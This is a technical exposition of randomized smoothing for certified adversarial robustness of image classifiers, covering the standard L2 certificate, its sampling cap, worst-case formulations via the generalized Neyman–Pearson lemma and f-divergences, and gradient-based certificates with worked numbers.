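# Tighter and input-dependent certificates in randomized smoothing

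## The standard smoothing certificate and what it leaves unused

Randomized smoothing is a method for building classifiers whose answer provably stays the same when someone alters the input slightly. Given an image that a neural network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually find an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for a person to notice that makes the network return a wrong class. The usual measure of a perturbation's size is the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the vector of pixel changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a perturbation of L2 norm 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

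Many defenses are known only to withstand the attacks their designers tried, and stronger attacks have later broken many of them. A certified defense comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction at a given input. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, no exact verification method had scaled past networks of moderate size (about 100,000 activations), and smoothing was the only certified defense shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

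The method turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. It runs f on many noisy copies of the input x, and g returns the class that f gives most often. Formally, g(x) is the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level, drawn independently in each input dimension. The probability that f returns the most likely class is the top-class probability, p_A.

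The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions (32 by 32 pixels in three color channels), so at σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector has length 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, while the certified perturbations have length around 1. The base classifier therefore has to recognize images that look very different from clean ones, and it normally needs training on noisy images to do so. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy degrades sharply on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without such training.

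### The certified radius

The central theorem of Cohen and colleagues uses two probabilities, p_A for the most likely class and p_B for the runner-up. It guarantees that g returns the same class for every perturbation of L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Since p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A, one can put 1 − p_A in its place, and the formula shrinks to the standard certificate:

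R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With only two classes, the formulas coincide. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. The radius falls to 0.64 at p_A = 0.9 and to zero at p_A = 0.5.

With more than two classes, the two-probability radius is never smaller than the one based on p_A alone, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that it can be positive even when p_A is below one half. If f returns the top class on 45% of noisy copies and no other class on more than 20%, the longer formula gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5, while the shorter one gives no certificate. Practitioners still mostly use the shorter formula. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) observes that estimating every class separately adds statistical error as the number of classes grows. Cohen and colleagues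 also found that the probability outside the top class tends to fall on a single runner-up, so 1 − p_A approximates p_B reasonably well.

Neither formula uses the architecture, weights or smoothness of f. The certificate depends only on the class probabilities, so it applies to any classifier without modification, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the model-agnostic or "black-box" property.

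### Why p_A alone gives nothing larger

Lecuyer and colleagues, using differential privacy, and Li and colleagues, using information theory, had already proved guarantees for Gaussian smoothing, but their radii were smaller than necessary. The radius of Cohen and colleagues is tight, meaning nobody can enlarge it without measuring something more about the classifier. They prove this by explicitly constructing the worst case.

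Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The noisy copies now come from a Gaussian centered at x + δ, while the only fact available about f is that it returns the top class with probability p_A around x. Among all classifiers with this property, we look for the one that returns the top class least often around x + δ. Its wrong answers should lie where they use up little probability under the old Gaussian and gain much under the new one. At a point z the ratio of the new density to the old is exp(aδᵀz + b), where a = 1/σ² and b does not depend on z. This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. So the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with the top class on the near side and a wrong class on the whole half-space beyond. (The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most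 powerful test between two statistical hypotheses.)

For the near side to hold probability p_A, the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the shift, the top class keeps the probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, this lower bound falls to 0.91 after a shift of 0.5 and to 0.63 after a shift of 1.0, and it reaches one half at 1.16. Levine and colleagues put the same fact as a limit on slope: the quantity Φ⁻¹(p_A) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

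For every perturbation longer than R, some half-space base classifier fits the measured p_A but changes its smoothed prediction under that perturbation. Hence p_A alone cannot certify any region that contains the ball of radius R and extends beyond it.

The certificate is tight for the worst classifier that fits the measurement, which may be very different from the one in use. If f is a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. But Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional classifier that returns the wrong class on a short interval around zero and the right class everywhere else. With σ = 1 and an interval from −0.61 to 0.61, the top-class probability at zero is about 0.54 and the certified radius is 0.1. Moving the input away from zero in either direction only reduces the share of noise that lands in the interval, so the smoothed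 classifier never changes its answer and its true radius is infinite. The certified radius is so much smaller because it is computed from p_A alone, which does not record where the classifier is wrong.

### The cap that sampling puts on the radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure of Cohen and colleagues estimates it from samples. It draws 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often f returns that class. From the count it computes a lower confidence bound that exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α = 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the procedure puts it into the formula; otherwise it abstains. The guarantee holds with probability at least 99.9% over the draw of the noise.

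*RRISE* (2026) still starts from this recipe, using the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence bound for a proportion. The bound is somewhat conservative, since it fails less often than the allowed probability α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a randomized version that fails with probability exactly α.

More seriously, the finite sample caps the radius that can be certified for very stable inputs. Suppose f returns the same class on all 100,000 noisy copies. A classifier that errs on 7 of every 100,000 copies would still do this about once in a thousand attempts, so the sample cannot rule out that error rate at the chosen confidence. After n unanimous samples, the lower bound on that class's probability is α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the procedure cannot certify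 a radius above about 3.8σ with these settings, even where the true radius is infinite.

More samples raise this cap very slowly, from about 3.2σ with 10,000 samples to about 4.35σ with a million, while computation time grows in proportion to the number of samples. Certification with 100,000 samples took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on 2019 hardware. *RRISE* puts the total for all 50,000 ImageNet test images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

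The cap is visible in results for whole test sets. The usual summary is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the procedure classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures, in percent, next to the cap for each noise level.

| Noise level σ | Cap on radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.5 |
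|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

At σ = 0.12 the procedure certifies 60% of the images at radius 0.25 and none at radius 0.5. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) call these sudden drops "certified accuracy waterfalls". Many images have certified radii just below the cap, but their true radii may be much larger, so the drops do not mean that the smoothed classifier becomes fragile at that distance.

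### Why one noise level is a compromise

The cap is a multiple of σ, so the obvious way to raise it is to add more noise. For an input at distance 1 from a flat decision boundary, the true radius is 1 at every noise level. The cap limits the certificate to 0.38 at σ = 0.1 and to 0.95 at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5, the true p_A is about 0.977, which 100,000 samples can estimate well, so the certificate comes close to 1.

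But noise also destroys the content that distinguishes classes. In the table, accuracy at radius zero falls from 83% to 47% as σ rises from 0.12 to 1.00. In Súkeník and colleagues' evaluation, misclassifications rose from 14.8% to 23.8% of inputs between the same noise levels, while abstentions rose from 3.8% to 29%. So most of the loss comes from abstentions, where no class reaches a provable majority. Some of these can be avoided, for instance by estimating p_B separately instead of setting it to 1 − p_A, but the rise in misclassifications would remain.

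The loss also varies by class. Heavy smoothing shrinks decision regions that are bounded or convex and expands the regions around them. Súkeník and colleagues cite measurements by Mohapatra and colleagues in which accuracy on cats, the worst class, fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1.

Better base classifiers have not removed the trade-off. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a system that removes the noise with a diffusion model (a network trained to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones) and then classifies the result. With σ = 0.25, it classifies 86.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certifies 57.0% at radius 0.5, but none at radius 1.0. With σ = 1.0, it certifies 19.3% at radius 1.0 and 2.2% at radius 2.5, but its accuracy falls to 48.0%. The paper uses 10,000 samples per image, so its caps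 are lower than those in the table. The trade-off appears here with the same pretrained classifier at every noise level, as it did when Cohen and colleagues trained a separate one for each.

A single σ therefore has to be used for inputs that are best served by different noise levels. Near a decision boundary, low noise preserves the correct answer, and a large radius isn't possible anyway. Far from the boundary, p_A is close to 1, the cap limits the radius, and higher noise would certify a larger one. Sun and colleagues computed the σ that gives the largest certified radius for each CIFAR-10 test image and found that it varies substantially between images.

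### What the certificate leaves unused

The sampling procedure reduces 100,000 evaluations of the network to one count. Each evaluation pairs a known noise vector with a prediction, so the samples also contain information about where in the neighborhood f goes wrong and how quickly p_A changes as the input moves. Levine and colleagues ask how much knowing this rate of change, the gradient of the smoothed probability, can increase the radius. Any such measurement rules out some of the base classifiers consistent with p_A, and if it rules out the half-space, the worst case must be milder.

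Gaussian noise with equal spread in every direction certifies a round ball, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) points out. The ball's radius cannot exceed the distance to the nearest change of class. A classifier may tolerate far larger changes in some directions than in others, for example along features that are irrelevant to the class, but the certificate does not cover those larger changes.

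Finally, the noise level is the same for all inputs, although the best level differs between them. The proof above does not cover choosing σ for each input to avoid the compromise, because it compares two Gaussians of equal width, one at x and one at x + δ. If σ changes with the input, the widths can differ, and the half-space is no longer the worst case.

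## Certification as a worst case over all classifiers that fit the measurements

The standard certificate is proved by finding the base classifier that does worst at x + δ among those that match the measured top-class probability at x. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) extends this search to any list of measurements.

Suppose someone has measured k properties of the smoothed classifier at x. One of them is normally p_A, and others could be its gradient or its higher derivatives. Write h(z) for the probability that a candidate smoothed classifier assigns to the top class at a point z. For each perturbation δ the problem is then to

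minimize h(x + δ) over all smoothed classifiers h that agree with the k measurements at x.

If the minimum exceeds one half, every classifier that fits the measurements still returns the top class at x + δ. The deployed classifier is one of them, so δ does not change its prediction. The certified region consists of all δ that pass this test.

Every candidate h must be the smoothed version of some base classifier under the same noise. Without this condition, a function could match all the measurements at x and drop to zero at points right next to x. The minimization also runs separately for each δ, so different perturbations may have different worst-case classifiers. In the standard proof, for example, the worst-case base classifier is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

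The standard certificate is the case k = 1, where p_A is the only constraint. The half-space attains the minimum, and the certified region is the ball of radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

A further constraint can only remove candidate classifiers, so the minimum over the remaining set cannot be lower, and the certified region either grows or stays the same. When the measurements are estimated by sampling, however, each comes with a confidence bound. To keep the total failure probability at 0.001, the procedure must divide it among the bounds, which makes each one slightly looser. An extra measurement that excludes no candidates can therefore slightly reduce the certified radius.

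The one-dimensional classifier of Cohen and colleagues, which errs only on an interval around zero, shows how much extra constraints can increase the certified radius. Its standard radius at zero is 0.1. By symmetry, its gradient at zero is zero. Adding this constraint excludes the half-line classifier, whose gradient there is nonzero, and raises the radius to about 0.43. Among all classifiers with the same p_A, this one has the largest possible second derivative at zero, because its correct answers lie as far out as they can. Adding the exact second derivative therefore excludes every other classifier (apart from differences of probability zero) and makes the radius infinite.

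Tightness is therefore relative to a list of measurements. The radius of 0.1 is tight given p_A, and the radius of 0.43 is tight given p_A and the gradient. The L2 radius can grow only if a measurement excludes the half-space. If the base classifier is a half-space, no correct measurement can exclude it, so the L2 radius does not change, although the region may still grow in other directions.

### The generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma

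The objective and the usual measurements are all averages over the same noise, which makes the problem manageable even though the candidates include every possible classifier on inputs with thousands of dimensions.

The top-class probability at x + δ is an average over noise vectors z drawn around x, in which each z counts with the weight

L(z) = exp(δᵀz/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

This is the density ratio from the standard proof, usually called the likelihood ratio. The measurements at x use other weights. The weight is 1 for p_A and z/σ² for the gradient, and the weights for second derivatives involve products of two coordinates of z. These polynomial weights are called moment functions. The task is to choose the noise vectors on which the base classifier returns the top class so that the average weighted by L is as small as possible while the other averages equal their measured values.

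According to the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Chernoff and Scheffé published in 1952, the worst-case classifier returns the top class exactly where

L(z) < c₁w₁(z) + … + c_k w_k(z).

Here w₁, …, w_k are the weights of the measurements, and the constants c₁, …, c_k are set so that the worst-case classifier matches the measurements. One can read L(z) as the penalty for including the point z and the right-hand side as the point's contribution toward meeting the constraints. The worst-case classifier includes the points whose contribution exceeds their penalty.

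Mohapatra and colleagues prove this by comparing the worst-case classifier with any other classifier that fits the measurements. The points the other classifier adds contribute at least their value to the objective, and the points it drops contribute at most theirs. Both classifiers satisfy the same constraints, so the added and dropped points have the same total value. The exchange therefore cannot lower the objective.

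If p_A is the only measurement, the right-hand side is a constant and the rule gives the half-space again. Adding the gradient makes the right-hand side a linear function of z, which curves the boundary. Measuring under a second noise distribution adds another likelihood ratio to the sum. In each case, the search over all classifiers reduces to a search for a few constants.

The lemma also works with confidence bounds in place of exact values. If a constant c_i is positive, a lower bound on the i-th measurement is enough. If c_i is negative and only a lower bound is available, one can drop that constraint, as Mohapatra and colleagues do in their gradient certificate. Dropping a constraint can only lower the minimum, so the certificate stays sound.

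### What unlimited information would give

Mohapatra and colleagues use a property of Gaussian smoothing to work out how far this could go if one kept adding measurements. The smoothed probability at x is the integral of f(y) times a Gaussian density centered at x. Since x enters only through the density, differentiating with respect to x doesn't require differentiating f. The smoothed probability therefore has derivatives of every order, even though f's output jumps from one class to another.

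They then prove that this function is real analytic with an infinite radius of convergence, meaning that its Taylor series around any point converges to the function everywhere. For points within a distance R of the starting point in every coordinate, the proof bounds the terms of the series so that the ratio of each bound to the one before is at most 2R/(σ√(k+1)) at order k. This ratio goes to zero as k grows, however large R is.

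Two smoothed classifiers with all the same derivatives at x are therefore the same function. If all derivatives at x were known, only one smoothed classifier would fit them, so the minimum would equal the true probability at every point. The certified region would then be exactly the set where the top class has probability above one half.

In practice, nobody can get close to this by measuring derivatives, because a function of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 first derivatives, about 4.7 million distinct second derivatives and about 4.8 billion distinct third derivatives.

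Measurement precision is a harder obstacle. If the one-dimensional classifier is also wrong on all points beyond 6, p_A at zero falls by about one part in a billion and the low-order derivatives hardly change, but the smoothed classifier now returns the wrong class for inputs beyond about 6. Any sampling error therefore makes the example's infinite radius finite. Sampling error caps the standard certificate for the same reason.

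Even with complete information about the top class, the test cannot certify an input where that class leads with less than half of the probability, because it requires the class to keep more than half. Mohapatra and colleagues accept this limitation and assume that the classifier abstains at such inputs. Their general definition compares the classes directly, and they introduce the threshold of one half as a simplification.

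### Whether the impossibility results still apply

Several papers from 2020 prove that smoothing cannot certify large radii in high dimensions for perturbations measured in certain other norms. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that these results "can not hold" for certificates that use higher-order information.

The results concern ℓp norms with p above 2, which give more weight to the largest individual changes. The ℓ∞ norm, the extreme case, is the largest change to any single input value. A perturbation that changes all d values by ε has an ℓ∞ norm of ε but an L2 norm of ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a certified L2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/√3,072, which is between four and five brightness steps out of 255. For an ImageNet photograph with about 150,000 input values, the same L2 radius guarantees less than one step.

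Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) show in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that other noise distributions hardly help, for a broad class of noise drawn independently in each dimension. For p above 2, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks with dimension at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), the rate that Gaussian noise achieves. Their proof uses a base classifier that compares the sum of all input values with a threshold. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, while changing every value by ε moves the sum by εd, so a change of the order of σ/√d per value is enough to flip the prediction.

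Kumar and colleagues define the largest certifiable radius as one that holds for all classifiers with given probabilities for the two most likely classes. Their theorem does not cover a certificate that uses a measurement ruling out the summing classifier, so Mohapatra and colleagues are right about this result.

The limit in Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, is wider. It covers every smoothing scheme that uses only "the probabilities of labels" on randomly perturbed inputs, even if the noise varies arbitrarily with the input. Reading this phrase to exclude the gradient fits their framework better, because their certificates take a single probability as input. A looser reading could also cover the gradient, since it too comes from labels on perturbed inputs, but the gradient depends on which noise vector produced which label, and a label probability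 discards that pairing.

However, knowing the exact region would yield large certified radii for every p only if the smoothed classifier were robust at those distances, so Mohapatra and colleagues go too far when they infer that it would always do so. If the base classifier is the summing classifier, the flip that Kumar and colleagues construct does happen, and complete information would only confirm the small radius. Better measurement can raise the certified radius only as far as the true radius.

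There is some evidence that finite information can overcome the dimension barrier. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that one extra probability, measured under a second noise distribution, can certify an L2 radius that grows with √d if the base classifier is essentially never wrong under smaller noise. The paper also proves that in a two-class problem, one ideally chosen distribution gives the exact radius. That distribution would have to cover exactly the inputs that the base classifier assigns to one class, and this set is hard to find for a neural network.

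### Labels, scores and structure

All the measurements so far need only the base classifier f's class label for each noisy input. The gradient, for instance, is the average of the noise vector divided by σ², with the vector replaced by zero whenever f does not return the top class. None of the measurements requires differentiating the network, so these certificates treat it as a black box, as the standard one does.

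Most networks also produce a numerical score for each class. Averaging scores between 0 and 1 instead of counting labels does not by itself improve the certificate. An average score of 0.8 gives the same certificate as a label probability of 0.8, because the lemma already allows candidates with intermediate values and the worst case still uses only 0 and 1. The distribution of the scores is more informative than their average. If the score is 0.8 on every noisy copy, a half-space that scores 1 on 80% of the copies and 0 on the rest no longer fits the measurements. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* reports better guarantees on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the certificate uses this distribution.

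Knowing the model's structure shrinks the set of candidate classifiers. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues tighten their guarantee by assuming that the base classifier is a decision tree, so the stronger guarantee holds only for decision trees.

### The f-divergence formulation

*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) gives a parallel formulation. It uses a function ψ on noisy inputs, called the specification. For classification, ψ is +1 where f returns the top class, −1 where it returns a given rival and 0 elsewhere, so its average over the noise is the top class's lead over that rival. The prediction is safe if this average stays non-negative under every noise distribution that an attacker can produce by moving the input.

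Those distributions are Gaussians with shifted centers. The framework replaces them with a larger set that is easier to handle, namely all distributions ν′ whose f-divergence from the original noise ν is below some bound. An f-divergence is the average, under ν, of φ(ν′/ν), where ν′/ν is the ratio of the densities and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The "f" refers to φ, not to the base classifier. With φ(t) = t log t, the f-divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals r²/(2σ²) for two Gaussians whose centers are a distance r apart.

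Suppose we know only a lower bound θ_a on the probability of the top class and an upper bound θ_b on that of the runner-up. *CRFL* (2021), which applies the method to noise on a model's parameters, notes that Dvijotham and colleagues call this case "information-limited". The test here has only three unknowns, as Rose and Oprea (2026) set out in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. It minimizes ζ_a − ζ_b over all probabilities (ζ_a, ζ_b, ζ_c) that sum to one and whose divergence from (θ_a, θ_b, 1 − θ_a − θ_b) is within the bound. The prediction is certified if this minimum is non-negative.

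Using the larger set can reduce the certified radius. For two classes with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the Kullback–Leibler divergence alone gives a certified radius of 0.90, while the standard certificate gives 1.16. The hockey-stick divergences, which measure how much ν′/ν exceeds a chosen threshold, recover the tight certificate when used at all thresholds.

In return, the method needs only an upper bound on a divergence and no explicit worst-case classifier. Rose and Oprea rely on this property to certify against tampering with training data. Their noise combines random subsampling of the training set with noise on features and labels, and the resulting distribution has so many components that its likelihood ratio is generally intractable.

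Dvijotham and colleagues also treat a "full-information" setting, in which ψ itself is known and not just the class probabilities. For class labels, this extra knowledge does not improve the certificate. The set of allowed distributions includes ones that move probability to any part of the input space, so the minimum depends only on how often ψ takes each value under ν, not on where it does. With labels, ψ has three possible values, and their frequencies are the class probabilities. The certified radius for the one-dimensional classifier above therefore stays at 0.1 even though f is completely known. With numerical scores, ψ can take many values, and knowing their full distribution can enlarge the certificate.

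## The certificate from the gradient

After p_A, the simplest thing to measure about a smoothed classifier is the gradient of the smoothed top-class probability at x. It points in the direction where that probability rises fastest, and its length is the rate of the rise. The standard certificate must allow for the steepest fall from x possible for any smoothed classifier with the same p_A. If the measured gradient is shorter than this worst case permits, the worst-case half-space is inconsistent with the measurements, and a larger radius can be proved.

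Mohapatra and colleagues and Levine and colleagues derived this certificate independently in 2020. Their results for L2 perturbations are identical, but their names for the certificate differ. Mohapatra and colleagues call it "first-order" because it uses a measured gradient in addition to p_A, which they count as zeroth-order information. Levine and colleagues call it "second-order" because its proof limits a second derivative. The standard certificate follows from a limit on the slope of Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the new one from a limit on how fast that slope can change. The names have caused some confusion. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) credits the two papers with using "first-order or second-order information", although both certificates use only p_A and the gradient. The name "gradient certificate" avoids this problem.

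The theorem needs only the length of the gradient, G. Write φ for the density of the standard normal distribution. For every perturbation δ, the top-class probability at x + δ is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a′ + p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a′) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where a′ is the unique solution of

φ(Φ⁻¹(a′ + p_A)) − φ(Φ⁻¹(a′)) = σG.

The left side of the second equation decreases as a′ grows, so a computer can find a′ quickly. The lower bound on the probability decreases as ‖δ‖ grows, and the certified radius is the value of ‖δ‖ at which this bound reaches one half. A shorter gradient gives a larger radius, so with sampled estimates the certificate stays sound if one uses a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on G.

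### From the half-space to the slab

The proof first reduces the problem to one dimension. Suppose the attacker moves the input x a distance r in some direction, and let t be the position of a noisy copy along that direction, measured from x in units of σ. As in the standard proof, the likelihood ratio depends only on t, so the proof can average the base classifier over all other directions and keep only g(t), the share of noisy copies at position t that receive the top class.

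The measurements put two constraints on g. Its average over the noise is p_A. The average of t·g(t) is σ times the slope of the smoothed probability in the attack direction, and this slope is at least −G.

By the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst g equals 1 where

exp(rt/σ − r²/(2σ²)) < c₀ + c₁t

and 0 elsewhere. The left side is an exponential curve and the right side is a straight line. Such a curve crosses a line at most twice, and it lies below the line only between the crossings. The worst-case classifier therefore returns the top class on a single interval of t. In the full input space this is a slab, the layer between two parallel flat boundaries, with wrong answers on both sides.

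The measured p_A and the slope determine where the boundaries lie. The wrong answers have total probability 1 − p_A, of which a′ lies behind x, on the side away from the attack, and the remaining 1 − p_A − a′ lies ahead. Moving wrong answers from behind x to ahead of it makes the slope more negative and lowers the probability of the right answer after the attack. The worst attack direction is therefore the one with the most negative slope. That direction is directly opposite the gradient, and its slope is −G. Substituting −G for the slope gives the theorem.

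For a given p_A, the gradient is longest when all the wrong answers lie ahead, so that a′ = 0. Its length is then

φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ,

and the slab has become a half-space. The theorem returns the standard radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so measuring the gradient gains nothing for L2 perturbations. For any shorter gradient, some wrong answers must lie behind x. An attacker who moves forward leaves them behind, and they contribute less and less to the error.

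Take σ = 1 and p_A = 0.8, so the wrong answers have probability 0.2. The longest possible gradient is 0.28. With a gradient of this length, all 0.2 lies ahead of x, beyond a boundary at distance 0.84, and the radius is also 0.84. With a gradient half as long, about 0.154 lies ahead and 0.046 behind, the boundaries are at 1.02 and −1.68, and the radius is 1.01. With zero gradient, 0.1 lies on each side, the boundaries are at 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 1.27.

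Since Levine and colleagues construct the slab explicitly, the certificate is tight given p_A and G. Knowing the gradient's direction as well would not increase the L2 radius, because the same slab can be rotated to any direction.

### A limit on curvature

The theorem also limits how suddenly the smoothed probability of any Gaussian-smoothed classifier can begin to fall, whereas the standard certificate limits only how steeply it can fall. At σ = 1, p_A = 0.8 and zero gradient, the probability can drop by only about 0.002 over a distance of 0.1, compared with 0.029 when the gradient is unknown. Over a distance of 1.0, the lower bounds are 0.60 when the gradient is known to be zero and 0.44 when it is unknown.

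Levine and colleagues call this a "curvature-like" bound. They took the idea from Singla and Feizi, who obtained larger certificates for shallow networks by bounding how fast the network's own gradient changes. For a smoothed classifier, the bound follows from the Gaussian noise and holds for every base classifier, so it doesn't have to be computed for each one.

The bound also means that smoothing cannot produce every function that respects the slope limit. Suppose Φ⁻¹(p_A) rose in a straight line at the greatest allowed slope, 1/σ, reached a sharp peak and then fell at the same slope. This function would respect the slope limit everywhere, but no smoothed classifier can produce it. At any point where the slope is 1/σ, the base classifier has to be a half-space, and for a half-space Φ⁻¹(p_A) is a straight line with no peak. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*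 (2023), a survey, treats the curvature limit as a weakness that restricts where smoothing is useful. The limit reduces the range of functions available, but it also makes the larger radii provable.

### What the best case is worth

A zero gradient gives the largest possible gain. The worst case is then the symmetric slab with boundaries at distance σt from x, where t = Φ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2), and the radius R solves

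Φ(t − R/σ) − Φ(−t − R/σ) = 1/2.

The table gives radii for σ = 1, next to the standard radius for a classifier that errs half as often.

| p_A | Longest possible gradient | Radius at that gradient (standard) | Radius at half that gradient | Radius at zero gradient | Standard radius with half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.386 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
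| 0.99 | 0.027 | 2.33 | 2.43 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

A zero gradient nearly triples the radius at p_A = 0.6, but adds only about 50% at p_A = 0.8 and 11% at p_A = 0.99. In absolute terms, the gain is largest near p_A = 0.7 and never exceeds about 0.46σ. When the gradient is half its maximum length, more than half of this gain is lost.

The last two columns show why the gain is so small. Putting half of the wrong answers in front of x and half behind is enough to make the gradient zero, so they don't need to surround x evenly. An attacker who moves forward still meets half of the original failure probability, arranged in the worst possible way. The radius can therefore never exceed the standard radius for a classifier with half the errors. It stays slightly below that because the contribution from the errors behind x shrinks only gradually as the attacker moves. At p_A = 0.6, they still contribute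 about 0.06 when the attacker reaches the certified radius, so that row shows 0.68 instead of 0.84.

Halving the failure probability adds little to the certified radius of very stable inputs. With 100,000 samples, the standard certificate is at most about 3.8σ, which it reaches when all the samples agree. Halving the failure probability at that point would add about 0.17σ. Doubling the number of samples would add the same amount, because the upper bound on the failure probability is inversely proportional to the number of samples when they all agree.

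Levine and colleagues call this "a fundamental negative result". Because the certificate is tight, no proof can give a larger L2 radius from p_A and the gradient alone, even with their exact values. The gain is even smaller when the gradient is estimated from samples.

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the small gains to existing methods already giving "near-optimal" L2 radii. This is true in comparison with other certificates based on p_A and the gradient, but the classifier's true radius may be far larger. Suppose a base classifier returns the top class inside a large ball around a CIFAR-10 image and errs everywhere outside it, with p_A = 0.8 at σ = 1. By symmetry the gradient is zero, so the gradient certificate gives 1.27, while the true radius is about 8. A typical noise vector has length 55 and is almost perpendicular to any given perturbation, so a perturbation of length r adds only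 about r² to the squared distance from the center. The squared length of the noise itself varies by about 78 (one standard deviation), so a small r² has little effect.

The slab and the ball have the same p_A and the same gradient but differ in how the decision boundary curves around x. Ettedgui and colleagues study the effect of this curvature on certificates based on a single probability, using uniform noise inside a ball instead of Gaussian noise. For cone-shaped decision boundaries, they prove that the gap between the certified and the true worst-case probability widens as the boundary curves more sharply. In the extreme case, the gap approaches 1, its largest possible value, as the dimension grows. The ball example shows that measuring the gradient at x does not close such a gap.

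Another way to rule out the slab is to assume that the base classifier's scores cannot change faster than a known rate, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* does. The slab violates this assumption because it switches abruptly between right and wrong. However, the certificate then applies only to base classifiers that satisfy the assumption.

The gradient helps most for inputs in the middle of a class that has other classes on several sides. There the smoothed probability is near a local maximum and its gradient is small. Levine and colleagues illustrate this on the Swiss roll, a two-dimensional data set in which two classes wind around each other. Most radii hardly change, because the standard certified regions of the two classes already almost touch along much of the boundary. The noticeable increases occur in the class that the other surrounds, especially near its center.

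### Comparing several classes

So far the certificate only checks that the top class keeps more than half of the probability. Applying the same theorem to "not class B" gives an upper bound on the probability of a rival class B after the attack. With gradients for several classes, one could certify x if the lower bound for the top class is above the upper bound for every rival.

The standard two-probability formula compares the top class only with the runner-up, but Levine and colleagues point out that this is not enough when the certificate also uses gradients. A less likely class with a longer gradient may be able to reach a higher probability than the runner-up can. Suppose σ = 1 and the runner-up has probability 0.20 and zero gradient, while a third class has probability 0.15 and the longest gradient possible at that value. After a perturbation of length 1, the runner-up can have at most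 0.40, while the third class can reach 0.49. The procedure therefore has to estimate a gradient for every competing class and check each one.

The resulting certificate would be sound but perhaps not tight, because each limit comes from a separate worst-case classifier and a single base classifier may not be able to reach all of them at once.

### The shape of the certified region

The L2 radius depends only on the direction in which the region extends least. Mohapatra and colleagues compute how far the region extends in every other direction, which depends on the direction of the gradient.

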